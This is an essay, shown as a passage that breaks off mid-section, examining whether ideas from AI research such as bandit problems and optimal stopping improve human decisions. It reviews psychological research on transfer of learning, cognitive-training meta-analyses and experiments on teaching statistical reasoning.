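# Do Ideas from AI Research Improve Human Reasoning?

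## The claim that ideas from AI improve human thinking

To build machines that learn, predict and choose, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have developed or borrowed exact accounts of problems that people also face. These include how long to search before accepting an offer, when to leave a familiar option for an unknown one, and how far to trust a pattern in a small amount of data. Several writers have claimed that people who learn these accounts think and decide better.

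The claim is about transfer, which is what psychologists call using something learned in one situation to do better in a different one. Near transfer is to tasks that closely resemble the training, while far transfer is to tasks that share little with it on the surface. Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning makes performance on a new task worse. Most of the claims about AI ideas require far transfer, as when someone reads about slot machines in a computer science book and then picks better restaurants.

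### Who makes the claim

The best-known statement of this claim is *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), by Brian Christian, a writer who studied computer science and philosophy, and Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and cognitive scientist. Christian explained the book's thesis in an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He argued that problems people think of as peculiarly human, such as finding a home, choosing a partner or arranging a messy office, correspond, in some cases quite precisely, to standard problems in computer science, so people can learn from the solutions.

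A second group of writers was associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of advanced AI and its safety. They started from the ideal agent, a reasoner that draws the best possible conclusions from what it has. In *Minds*, a 2015 introduction to essays by the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he gained what understanding of rationality he had by wrestling with the problem of building a general AI. Yudkowsky thought it was difficult to turn that understanding into advice, and compared the task to inventing a martial art from physics, game theory and anatomy.

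Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Critch later co-wrote MIRI's main paper on ideal reasoning. A writer for Vice, quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, described CFAR in 2016 as a group that "teaches people to think more like computers". That description fits only part of what CFAR taught. Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021) compares attention to a computer's working memory and has a lesson on "saving state", which means writing down or otherwise fixing a conclusion so that one can recover it later. But its best-supported material comes mainly from psychology, economics, game theory and decision theory.

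Salamon wrote in a December 2025 CFAR fundraising post that about 1,900 people had attended one of its programmes of at least four and a half days. The signs of success she picked out were friendships, conversations that reached people's real reasons for acting, a lively atmosphere and a setting friendly to truth-seeking. These may be valuable, but they don't measure whether people made better decisions. The workshops also had another purpose, since most donations to CFAR between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI.

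### Vocabulary, rules and better decisions

People who disagree about whether ideas from AI improve human thinking may be arguing about different claims. The weakest claim is that an idea gives people a useful vocabulary. A diner who knows the phrase "exploration and exploitation" (trying options to learn about them, and choosing the one that currently looks best) has a name for the choice between trying a new restaurant and returning to an old favourite. A stronger claim is that the idea gives people a rule to follow, such as "try new places early in your stay and go back to the best one late". The strongest is that people who learn the idea make measurably better decisions, so that the diner's meals over a month are better than they would have been without it.

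In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christian gives a slightly different list of benefits: explicit advice, a vocabulary for the structure of a problem, and a new picture of what rationality is. He does not list measured improvement. He reports from his own experience that having the vocabulary had been "invaluable". Benjamin Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours and joined the conversation, felt he should have learned these models at school. This testimony is decent evidence that people find the words useful, but it can't settle whether they choose better, because a person can enjoy having a name for a dilemma and then resolve it exactly as before.

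Proofs seem to give rules firmer support. Griffiths's favourite example, in Next Big Idea Club's *Why You Should Stop Agonizing Over Decisions, According to Computer Science*, is scheduling. Doing jobs in order of their deadlines provably minimizes the worst overrun on any deadline, and doing the shortest job first provably gets things off a to-do list as fast as possible. Griffiths says that neither goal quite describes his normal situation, but that knowing the two answers helps him think about how to be productive. So he took mostly vocabulary from the two theorems. A proof shows that a rule is best within a model, but not how often people's actual work fits that model.

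In the same interview, Christian says he keeps large piles of paper and used to feel he ought to organise them. Work on computer memory persuaded him that putting the last thing he handled back on top of the stack is about as good a system as he could have. Learning this may well have made him feel better, but it cannot have improved his filing, because he was already using that system.

### What has to go right at dinner

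The strongest claim holds only if the person notices that the idea applies, the situation meets the idea's assumptions, and acting on the idea works better than what the person would have done anyway. If any of these conditions fails, the person gains nothing and sometimes does worse.

A visitor who will eat out for thirty nights in a town she doesn't know faces a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs she can learn only by trying them (the name comes from slot machines). Christian explained the reasoning to Next Big Idea Club using a semester in Spain. The restaurant she picks on the first night is certain to be the best she knows in town. On the second night, a new place has an even chance of beating it. If she tries a new place every night in random order, each of the first *n* is equally likely to be the best of them, so the *n*th has a 1/*n*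 chance of taking the lead, which is one in ten by the tenth night. The value of a discovery also shrinks, since a great café found on night two leaves twenty-eight nights to enjoy it and one found on night thirty leaves none. Both facts favour exploring early and returning to favourites late.

None of this helps her if she doesn't think of dinner as a bandit problem. It looks like a question about hunger, distance and what her friends want. Even experts miss such connections. Christian and Griffiths asked the researchers they interviewed for the book whether their work had affected their own lives. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that maybe half had never thought about it, while the other half said of course it had. That is a rough recollection of conversations, not a count. But these researchers knew the mathematics thoroughly, and a casual reader of a popular book can hardly expect to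 be better at noticing when it applies.

Suppose she does notice. Griffiths says the trade-off arises when someone chooses among options that will come up again in the same or very similar form. Thirty dinners in one town fit that description well enough, but a single anniversary dinner does not. Other mismatches are harder to see. In the simplest bandit model, each machine's average payoff never changes, whereas restaurants lose their chefs and people tire of a favourite dish. Pulling a lever is also the only way to learn about a slot machine, but the visitor can read reviews, and good reviews reduce the need to explore.

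How much these complications matter depends on how exact a rule she wants. The rough lesson, to explore early, holds up under most of them, but an exact solution fails more easily. *Algorithms to Live By* prints a table for one such solution, the Gittins index, which scores each option by its record so far and by what further trials might reveal. The index assumes that future rewards lose value at a constant rate. If a dollar tomorrow is worth 99 cents today, for example, each later day reduces its value by the same proportion. Todd pointed out that anyone who produced the table at dinner would soon lose their friends' attention. Christian agreed, and added that the friends would also have to share a discount rate.

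Any improvement also has to be measured against what the visitor would have done anyway. Someone who has never heard of bandit problems will very likely try several places to eat in her first week and spend her last evening at the one she liked best. Christian concedes that people's defaults are reasonable in many cases. In those cases, the idea explains a good habit without improving it. Any gain would come from changing poor habits, such as eating for a month at a tolerable place found on the first night, or still trying new places on the last evening.

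Some simple arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Let *n* now stand for the share of dinners at which she thinks of the idea, and *f* for the share of those at which its assumptions hold well enough. Let *g* be the gain over her usual choice when they hold, *h* the loss when they don't, and *c* the cost of the extra thought. Her average gain per dinner is

*n* × (*f* × *g* − (1 − *f*) × *h* − *c*).

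Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks of the idea at one dinner in five and it fits half of those times. On a ten-point scale of enjoyment, she gains two points when it fits and loses one when it doesn't. Either way, she loses another 0.1 points to the effort of considering it. The average gain is 0.08 points per dinner. If the idea fits only a third of the time, the result is slightly negative. An idea can therefore be correct and occasionally very helpful, but have almost no effect on the average decision.

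Measuring the benefit therefore requires comparing visitors who learned the idea with similar visitors who did not, over many dinners. Christian notes that the 37 per cent rule, the best strategy for a well-known search problem, fails almost two-thirds of the time even when people follow it perfectly. A single dinner, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether the visitor made a good decision or the book helped.

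### Describing people, defining the ideal and giving advice

Part of the confusion about AI ideas comes from mixing up three kinds of statement, which decision researchers call descriptive, normative and prescriptive. "Diners drop a restaurant after one bad meal" is descriptive because it makes a claim about how people behave. "The best policy is the one with the highest expected total enjoyment over thirty nights" is normative because it defines an ideal. "Try somewhere new every night of the first week" is prescriptive because it gives advice, which should be judged by whether people who receive it do better.

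Standard ideals of rationality are not advice by themselves, because they leave out the work of thinking. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) says that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent can perform every computation relevant to its decision. With ten restaurants and thirty nights, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of dinners. Much more efficient methods exist than listing them all, but a person deciding where to eat won't run those either.

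Christian thinks computer science has an advantage over other accounts of rationality because computer scientists consider from the start how much time and other resources computation uses. His example is the Linux operating system. Around 2003, as he recalls, its developers replaced the scheduler, which decides which task the processor does next, with one that ranked tasks less accurately but more than made up for it by leaving more time to do them. If thinking uses time and resources, quick and imperfect methods can be the rational ones, and the ideal starts to look more like ordinary human behaviour. I find no fault with that as a principle.

 

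However, a method that is easy for a computer may be useless to a person. A laptop can calculate a Gittins index instantly, but a diner at a restaurant has to look it up in a printed table.

The gap between theory and practice is widest for logical induction, a method from MIRI that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with further computation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that it does not make decisions. People can't follow the algorithm themselves, so if it helps them at all, it must do so by changing their idea of good reasoning.

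Even advice written for people can have little effect on them. CFAR's handbook opens with a warning that its staff do not know what happens when someone reads it without attending a workshop. They guess that usually not much happens, and Sabien compares reading the handbook to reading about how to swing a tennis racket.

### Where the ideas came from

Several of the "AI ideas" in this literature are older than the field of AI, which got its name in the mid-1950s. William R. Thompson published on a version of the bandit problem in 1933. He had in mind a doctor who must divide patients between two treatments while the evidence is still coming in. The statistician Herbert Robbins returned to the problem in 1952. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that John Gittins arrived at his index in the 1970s while advising Unilever on how to divide money among projects. Mathematicians developed optimal stopping,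 the problem of when to stop searching and accept an option, in the mid-twentieth century. Statisticians worried about overfitting, which means matching the accidents of past data so closely that predictions of new data get worse, long before machine learning made the word common.

Logical induction has a better claim to be called an idea from AI. Researchers at MIRI developed it, and the summary of Critch's 2016 talk *Logical induction: progress in AI alignment* describes the work as part of an effort to reason about highly advanced AI systems before they exist. But it addresses the older problem of how to be reasonably unsure of something that pure thought could settle, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

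These origins affect what counts as transfer from AI. Few ideas qualify if AI researchers must have originated them, but much of statistics qualifies if they only need to use them. The broader definition makes the claim easier to support, because experiments on teaching people statistics then count as evidence. It also means AI deserves less credit, because a good statistics course might have had the same effect. To isolate what AI adds, an experimenter would have to compare people who learned about bandit problems or overfitting from computer science with people who learned the same ideas elsewhere.

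Computer scientists mainly added workable methods to the ideas they inherited, and attention to how much computation they require. Thompson had patients in mind when he first worked on what became bandit methods. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he hoped his book would nudge American drug regulators towards using these methods in clinical trials, on the grounds that computer scientists had relied on them for decades.

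## Transfer of learning: when knowledge carries over to new situations

Teachers once defended Latin and geometry by arguing that hard subjects strengthen the mind in general. This doctrine, called formal discipline, held that the mind has separate faculties, such as reasoning and memory, and that a pupil who exercises one of them on Latin grammar can later use it on anything. Psychologists have mostly abandoned the idea of separate faculties, but the belief that studying certain subjects improves thinking in general survives. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (Cresswell and Speelman, 2020) quotes a British government inquiry which held that mathematical training "disciplines the mind". *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer, 2021) quotes Bill Gates's view that learning to program "stretches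 your mind" and helps in all domains.

The claim that ideas from AI research improve human reasoning could mean that studying algorithms sharpens the mind as a whole, or, more narrowly, that someone can learn a particular idea and apply it somewhere new. Psychologists have tested both versions and found more support for the narrower one.

### Identical elements

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the theory of formal discipline in 1901. They had people practise a narrow task, such as estimating the areas of paper rectangles, until they were much better at it. Then they tested them on tasks that seemed to need the same faculty, such as estimating the areas of larger rectangles or other shapes. If practice had strengthened a general ability to judge size, most of the improvement should have carried over. According to Thorndike's later summary, people improved less than half as much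 on different shapes of the same size as they did on the shapes they had practised.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". If so, transfer between similar tasks (near transfer) should be common, and transfer between dissimilar tasks (far transfer) should be rare. Learning Latin, for example, should help much more with Italian than with calculus.

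Thorndike's account doesn't specify what counts as an element. Choosing a slot machine and choosing a restaurant are both bandit problems, though slot machines and restaurants have almost nothing visible or tangible in common. If that shared structure counts as an element, then bandit theory could help people choose restaurants without contradicting Thorndike. Only experiments can show whether people can use a shared structure when the situations have little else in common.

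### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, and weaker rays would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour without harming the healthy tissue?

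One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up to a strong dose only where they meet. About one person in ten thinks of this without help.

Before seeing the puzzle, some of the students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all of them have mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. The solution is the same, although the mines threaten the army itself, whereas the strong ray threatens the surrounding tissue.

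The experimenters told some students that the story might help with the medical problem. In a typical experiment of this kind, about three-quarters of students produce the converging-rays solution with this hint, compared with about 30 per cent without it. Bauernschmidt later replicated the advantage of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

The students who missed the connection still remembered the story. In one experiment, they memorised it along with two irrelevant ones, and they could use it once someone told them to. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that this is why researchers compare performance with and without a hint. If the hint makes a large difference, people can work out how the old solution fits the new problem but have trouble thinking of it unprompted.

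So a person can have an idea without noticing that it applies. About one in ten people succeed with no help. The story raised that rate by about 65 percentage points when people also got a hint, but by only about 20 when they didn't. By this rough measure, people got less than a third of the possible benefit without a hint. The earlier arithmetic about restaurant dinners used an invented value of one in five for *n*, the share of occasions on which the visitor thinks of the idea. That value now looks reasonable, perhaps even too high.

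Giving people two examples and having them work out what the examples have in common improves transfer fairly reliably. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that students who wrote down a better general principle after reading two stories were more likely to solve the new problem, with or without a hint. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation strategies to novices and found that those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way of getting people to carry a structure over to new problems.

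When a popular book on algorithms explains the bandit problem with casinos, clinical trials and restaurants, it gives the reader three examples to compare. But the negotiation students who read both cases without comparing them benefited much less than those who compared them. I expect a reader to get more from the chapter by writing down what the casino and the clinical trial have in common than by simply enjoying the examples.

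Christensen and Schunn (2005) found more hopeful evidence that people can notice a connection unprompted. They gave people insight problems, let them get stuck, and later showed them relevant clues without pointing them out. People solved the old problems more often after seeing a clue than they usually did after unrelated tasks. Perhaps, then, someone who is already struggling with a decision when they come across an idea is more likely to connect the two. But when Gick and Holyoak put the fortress story between two attempts at the tumour problem, students who got no hint still did much worse than those who got one.

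### How far it is from slot machines to a career

In 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci broke the single scale from "near" to "far" transfer into several. Two situations can differ in their subject matter, their physical setting, the time between them, the purpose of the activity, whether other people take part, and the form of the task (such as reading, talking or building something). Barnett and Ceci also distinguished what a person carries over (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), what kind of improvement researchers look for, and how much the person has to remember without help.

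A student who reads about bandit problems at twenty would need far transfer, on nearly every one of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, to apply what she learned when choosing between careers at thirty. Ten years have passed, and the subject has changed from gambling and probability to work. She read the book alone in her room, out of interest, but she makes the choice over months of interviews and conversations, with her partner involved and her livelihood at stake. She has to recall a general principle without being reminded of it, because the book gives no procedure for choosing a career. The improvement that matters is a better career, which is far harder to bring about or measure than a quicker answer to a puzzle.

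The tumour experiments were a much easier test of transfer. Students read the story and tried the problem in the same session, on paper, for the same experimenters. Only the subject matter was very different, yet most students without a hint still failed. Even small changes to the other dimensions can make transfer less likely. When researchers had students wait six minutes and then gave them the tumour problem in a different setting, the earlier stories did not help them.

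However, the woman choosing a career has months, while the student with the tumour problem has only a few minutes. She can ask herself which of the things she knows might bear on the choice, or take advice from someone who has read the same book. Either would act as a hint, and in the laboratory a one-sentence hint more than doubled the success rate. The experiments are therefore much less discouraging for people who look for a relevant idea than for those who expect it to come to mind unprompted.

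### Training that aims to strengthen the mind

Modern versions of formal discipline exercise a mental capacity in the hope of improving everything that depends on it. The best studied is training in working memory, the ability to briefly hold and manipulate information. Researchers have also tested chess lessons, music lessons and video games.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined the results of this research in a second-order meta-analysis (a meta-analysis of meta-analyses) covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 participants. They measured effects in *g*, the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 puts the average trained person ahead of about 69 per cent of the untrained.

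Placebo effects and publication bias can both inflate such figures. People who know they are getting special training may try harder or expect to do better. Comparing them with an active control group, which does some other demanding activity, removes much of this effect. Half the groups in these studies had about 20 people or fewer, while reliably detecting a realistic effect of 0.3 would take about 175 per group. A study that small can reach statistical significance only if it greatly overestimates the effect. Because journals prefer positive results, these overestimates are the most likely to be published.

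Sala and colleagues calculated the average effect with and without allowing for each problem:

| Average effect (*g*) | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training on other memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| All programmes on reasoning, language, school subjects and so on (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

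With both corrections, near transfer is smaller but still present. Far transfer falls to zero, with no real variation between programmes or age groups.

One of the methods here leans towards that answer, because when a statistical test gave no sign of a real effect in a group of studies, the researchers generally entered whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. They admit that choosing among corrections is somewhat arbitrary. The choice makes little practical difference, because the studies with active control groups show an average effect of only 0.04 before any correction for publication bias.

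Music may be an exception. Bigand and Tillmann, in *Near and far transfer: Is music special?*, reanalysed the data from a 2020 meta-analysis of music training by Sala and Gobet. They objected that it had left out near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups, which biased the comparison against music. They found a statistically significant effect of 0.234. The 2019 figures come from an earlier set of music studies, so the objection doesn't necessarily apply to them. But if Bigand and Tillmann are right, Sala and colleagues went too far in calling the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition.

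The more important limit for AI ideas is that these programmes had people practise a skill, such as recalling strings of digits, for weeks in the hope that a general capacity would grow with it. Someone who reads about the bandit problem instead learns a principle and hopes to recognise a case of it later. The zero in the table is strong evidence that studying algorithms doesn't make a person smarter all round. It doesn't measure whether people can apply a principle they have understood to a new situation, and the tumour experiments show that they sometimes can.

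### Learning to program

The closest test of the claim for computing comes from programming lessons. In *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018) pooled 105 studies with about 9,100 participants, mostly schoolchildren, who had 25 hours of lessons on average. The effect was 0.75 on programming itself, which they counted as near transfer, and 0.47 on everything else, which they counted as far transfer.

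That second figure is much higher than the 0.12 for memory training, chess and the rest, but it varies widely by subject. Creative thinking gained 0.73, mathematics 0.57, and reasoning and spatial skills 0.37 each, while literacy did not improve. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected roughly this pattern, with larger gains where the tasks overlap more. Some of the mathematics tested may be fairly close to the programming taught. Several studies taught children Logo, a language in which they write commands to draw geometric figures, and then tested them on geometry.

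The far-transfer figure also depends heavily on the comparison. Where the control group got no special treatment, it was 0.64. Where the control group got some other instruction, it was 0.15. About 70 per cent of all the effects in the meta-analysis came from comparisons with untreated groups, so the headline average mostly reflects the weaker design. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, had found the same drop in their meta-analyses of music and working-memory training for children:

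| Training and outcome | Untreated control group (*g*) | Active control group (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, far transfer | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Music, far transfer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, near transfer | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The last row is a useful check. If active control groups simply wiped out every effect, they would have wiped out that one too.

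The 0.15 figure compares programming with whatever the active control group did, so it is not the whole effect of learning to program. If the control group had a good mathematics lesson, for example, the figure measures how much better programming is than mathematics. That is the right comparison for a parent or a school deciding how to use 25 hours. It is also right for the claim about AI ideas, since a reader could have spent the same hours on a statistics textbook. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.15 would put the average programming student ahead of about 56 per cent of the comparison group, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

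There are other reasons for caution. Ten of the effects ranged from 2.1 to 8.6 standard deviations, which is hard to believe of any school lesson, and without them the far-transfer effect falls to 0.39. Published studies found larger far-transfer effects than unpublished reports and theses (0.58 against 0.43), although this difference disappears without the ten extreme results. In their 2021 article, Scherer and colleagues wrote that the evidence did not support strictly causal conclusions, because some of the studies were not randomized trials. They added that transfer doesn't happen automatically and that teachers have to teach for it, which takes time.

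### Mathematicians and logic puzzles

Mathematics has the longest history of claims like these. Cresswell and Speelman gave a set of well-known reasoning problems to 197 people at an Australian university, from first-year students with weak school mathematics to research mathematicians. One problem shows four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asks which to turn over to test the rule that every D has a 3 on its back. The right choice is the D and the 7, but most people pick the D and the 3, and only about a tenth of the general public get it right. In this study, 5 per cent of the weakest first-year students and 37 per cent of the academics got it right.

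Across the whole set, people with more mathematics generally solved more problems. But the researchers tested everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether studying mathematics caused the difference or people who were already better at such problems chose to study it. Students who like to stop and check an attractive answer, for example, may be more likely to take another mathematics course. There is some reason to suspect this, because the second-year students did about as well as the professors, which would be odd if each further year of training added much. Cresswell and Speelman also cite a study that followed 16-year-olds for a year and found no difference between those taking mathematics and those taking English literature on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

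Other studies they describe did find changes over time, only some of which were improvements. Mathematics students became better at rejecting invalid inferences from "if P then Q", such as concluding P from Q. But English mathematics students also became less willing to accept the valid inference from "not Q" to "not P".

One problem in the set fits the identical-elements account especially well. It asks whether a large or a small hospital will have more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies born are boys. The answer is the small one, because percentages vary more in small samples. The groups did not differ significantly on this problem, and 47 per cent of the academics got it right. Many mathematicians never study sampling in any depth, and without that knowledge, their years of work on proofs apparently gave them little advantage.

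### Puzzles with the same form and different rules

Gabriel and Mushtaq (2026), in *No Evidence of Transfer of Learning Between Problem-Solving Tasks*, ran a much more controlled test. In each puzzle, participants had 75 seconds to turn one string of symbols into another, using five rules for replacing some symbols with others. They trained on one of two sets of rules for four days and tried the other set at the start and at the end. The screen, instructions and type of puzzle stayed the same throughout, so the two tasks were very close on most of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions.

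Among the 56 people in the analysis, the median gain in the share of puzzles solved was 38 percentage points on the trained rules and 8 on the untrained ones. People also gained 8 points between their first two blocks of ordinary training, so they did about as well on their second attempt at the untrained puzzles as they would have without the four days of practice in between. They sped up more on these puzzles than practice alone would explain, but they may only have grown used to the task.

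This experiment is interesting because there was something to transfer. Gabriel and Mushtaq wrote a simple formula that predicts whether a string can still reach the goal, using features such as how much the two strings have in common. They fitted it to one set of rules, and it was right about 81 per cent of the time on the other set. A person could in principle have learned a similar sense of when a puzzle was going well and kept it when the rules changed, but people either didn't learn it or failed to reuse it.

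With 56 people and only 12 untrained puzzles before and after training, the experiment could have missed a small amount of transfer. Nobody explained a general principle to the participants, so the result is better evidence about practice than about teaching. Still, it is evidence against the idea that solving many problems of one kind makes people good at solving problems in general.

### Copying the wrong example

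In negative transfer, earlier learning misleads people, which is worse than not helping at all. The psychologist Brian Ross demonstrated this in 1984 with novices in probability, and *Abstract Knowledge and Reliance on Similarity in Statistical Problem Solving* (Micco, 1993) describes his experiment in detail. Ross taught four principles, each through a word problem with its own story. In one, readers of a film magazine chose among baby photographs of actresses. Each test problem had a new story, a story like the one taught with the right principle, or a story like the one taught with a different but related principle. Compared with their results on new stories, people did better when the familiar story went with the right principle and worse when it went with the wrong one.

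In later work Ross gave people the correct formula and asked them only to put the numbers in, but they still made mistakes. Someone might have studied an example in which randomly chosen golfers receive prizes, and then met a problem in which fishermen choose prizes at random. The number of prizes now belongs where the number of golfers went in the formula. But fishermen are more like golfers than prizes are, and people tended to put the number of fishermen there.

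This happens even to people who understand the principles, not only to beginners who have nothing but the example to go on. Micco trained half of her participants in the probability principles until a check showed that they understood them. When a problem's story resembled an earlier one that needed a different principle, these participants were still more likely to use the wrong procedure than when the story was new. She found the same with a second group, who had learned general rules for everyday reasoning. She attributes the errors to a shortcut in which people assume that problems that look alike have the same solution. That assumption is usually sensible, and it saves the effort of working from the principle each time.

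The same shortcut could mislead a visitor who learned about exploration from an example about restaurants. An anniversary dinner resembles that example, so the idea will come to mind easily and may persuade her to try somewhere new, even though she has nothing to gain from what she learns that evening. The idea might apply much better to a choice between jobs, but she probably will not think of it there because the choice looks so different from picking a restaurant.

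## Teaching people abstract rules of reasoning

The people who practised symbol puzzles for four days improved at those puzzles and little else, but nobody had taught them a general principle. In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues taught people a principle in its abstract form, then checked whether they used it when writing and talking about cars, colleges and baseball. Their experiments are the best evidence that a formal idea can change everyday reasoning.

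The principle was the law of large numbers, which holds that the larger a random sample is, the more closely it is likely to resemble the population. Most people already know some of this and wouldn't trust an opinion poll of five voters, but many will judge a college on one visit.

### Twenty-five minutes with an urn of gumballs

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught the law of large numbers to adults and high-school students from the New Jersey suburbs in sessions of about 25 minutes. One group read a four-page explanation and then watched an experimenter draw samples of one, then four, then 25 gumballs from a glass urn in which 70 per cent were blue. The experimenter noted on a blackboard how far each sample differed from the true mix. A second group instead read three everyday problems with worked answers,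 and a third had both lessons. Of the two comparison groups, one had no lesson and the other read a one-sentence definition with a brief example.

All 347 participants then wrote answers to a set of problems. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A coder who did not know what training each person had received judged whether each answer used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it did so well.

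| Training | Answers using a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Both lessons | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all answers that were good statistical ones. This share doubled from about 23 per cent with no lesson to about 46 per cent with both lessons.

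The worked examples all concerned measurable things, such as athletic results. People who studied them improved as much on problems about lotteries and personal liking, such as which college a student would enjoy, as they did on problems about measurable things. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, the researchers varied the subject of the examples. The untrained students used statistics in 53 per cent of their answers, and the trained groups in 72 to 81 per cent. No group did especially well on the kind of problem it had studied, although a strict theory of identical elements predicts that it would.

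However, the test booklet told trained people that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, and a similar hint accounted for most of the improvement in the tumour experiments. In Fong and colleagues' study, the hint didn't help without the lesson, since people who read only the definition got similar encouragement and did no better than those who got neither. But the lesson might have been much less useful without the hint.

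Their other results suggest that the hard part was again noticing that statistics applied. Across all the groups, people used statistics on 75 per cent of the problems with an obvious element of chance, but on only 33 per cent of those about personal liking. When they did use statistics, they used them about equally well on both kinds of problem.

Training could also have made people's reasoning worse, by leading them to complain about small samples when the sample was large. The researchers included seven problems to test for this. On four of them, training made no real difference to such mistakes. On the other three, trained people made them about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for untrained people, an increase much smaller than the gain from training.

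### The disappointing restaurant and the telephone survey

Fong and colleagues also asked people why a businesswoman who travels a good deal is usually disappointed when she returns to a restaurant where her first meal was excellent.

Suppose a woman has an outstanding first meal at a restaurant and is disappointed when she returns. One meal is a small sample, and an outstanding one is usually due partly to the restaurant and partly to luck, which is unlikely to repeat itself. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Most people first think that the chef has left or that her hopes were too high. About 5 per cent of college students with no training in statistics gave a statistical answer, compared with 80 per cent of a group of research scientists, nearly all with doctorates. In another version, a businessman in Japan can't read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it. Half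 of the untrained students gave a statistical answer to that version, because the pencil made the role of chance obvious.

The scientists differed from the students in much more than the statistics courses they had taken. They also differed in general ability and perhaps, as the researchers note, in their experience of excellent restaurants. The last experiment therefore compared students within a single course. The researchers randomly selected 193 men from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan and telephoned half in the first week of term and half in the last. They said they were conducting a campus survey of opinions on sport, and none of the students expressed suspicion.

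One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The share of students who gave a statistical explanation rose from 16 per cent at the start of the course to 37 per cent at the end. On a similar question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than the laboratory sessions provide, since nothing in the call reminded students of the course. Everyone in the survey had enrolled, so the difference can't be due to students who like statistics being better reasoners anyway.

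Two other questions showed no improvement, and the researchers could not say why. One asked students to criticise a large study of marriage and athletic performance. The other asked whether the better of two squash players should choose a one-point or a five-point tie-break. The right answer is five points, because a longer tie-break leaves less to luck. This was the only one of the four questions that asked for a choice, and a single question is weak evidence. Still, the course improved how students explained past events, and the survey found no sign that it improved what they would do. Even on the Rookie of the Year question, 63 per cent of students still gave a non-statistical explanation at the end of the statistics course.

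In *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), Fong and Nisbett studied how long the benefit of a short lesson lasts. They taught 231 students the law of large numbers, using examples from either sports or ability testing, and tested them on both subjects, either immediately or two weeks later. Students tested immediately did as well on the subject they had not studied as on the one they had. After two weeks, the benefit in the other subject was weaker but still present. The complete transfer in the 1986 laboratory sessions was therefore partly due to testing people within minutes of the lesson. Two weeks is also much shorter than the years that may pass before a reader uses an idea from a book.

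Kosonen and Winne later taught the law of large numbers in ordinary classrooms rather than a laboratory, to 276 students from middle school to university. The students' gains extended to everyday problems with different structures and topics.

### Psychologists, chemists and lawyers

If people learn particular rules of reasoning rather than becoming sharper in general, different kinds of education should improve different kinds of reasoning. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested this in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988) with graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They compared first-year with third-year students, then retested many of the first-years two years later.

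In one question, a mayor boasts that crime has fallen by 12 per cent since an unpopular police chief took office. Which fact would most undermine the boast? The best answer is that crime fell by 18 per cent over the same period in the two nearest cities of similar size. Scandals about the chief's business contacts don't bear on whether he reduced crime.

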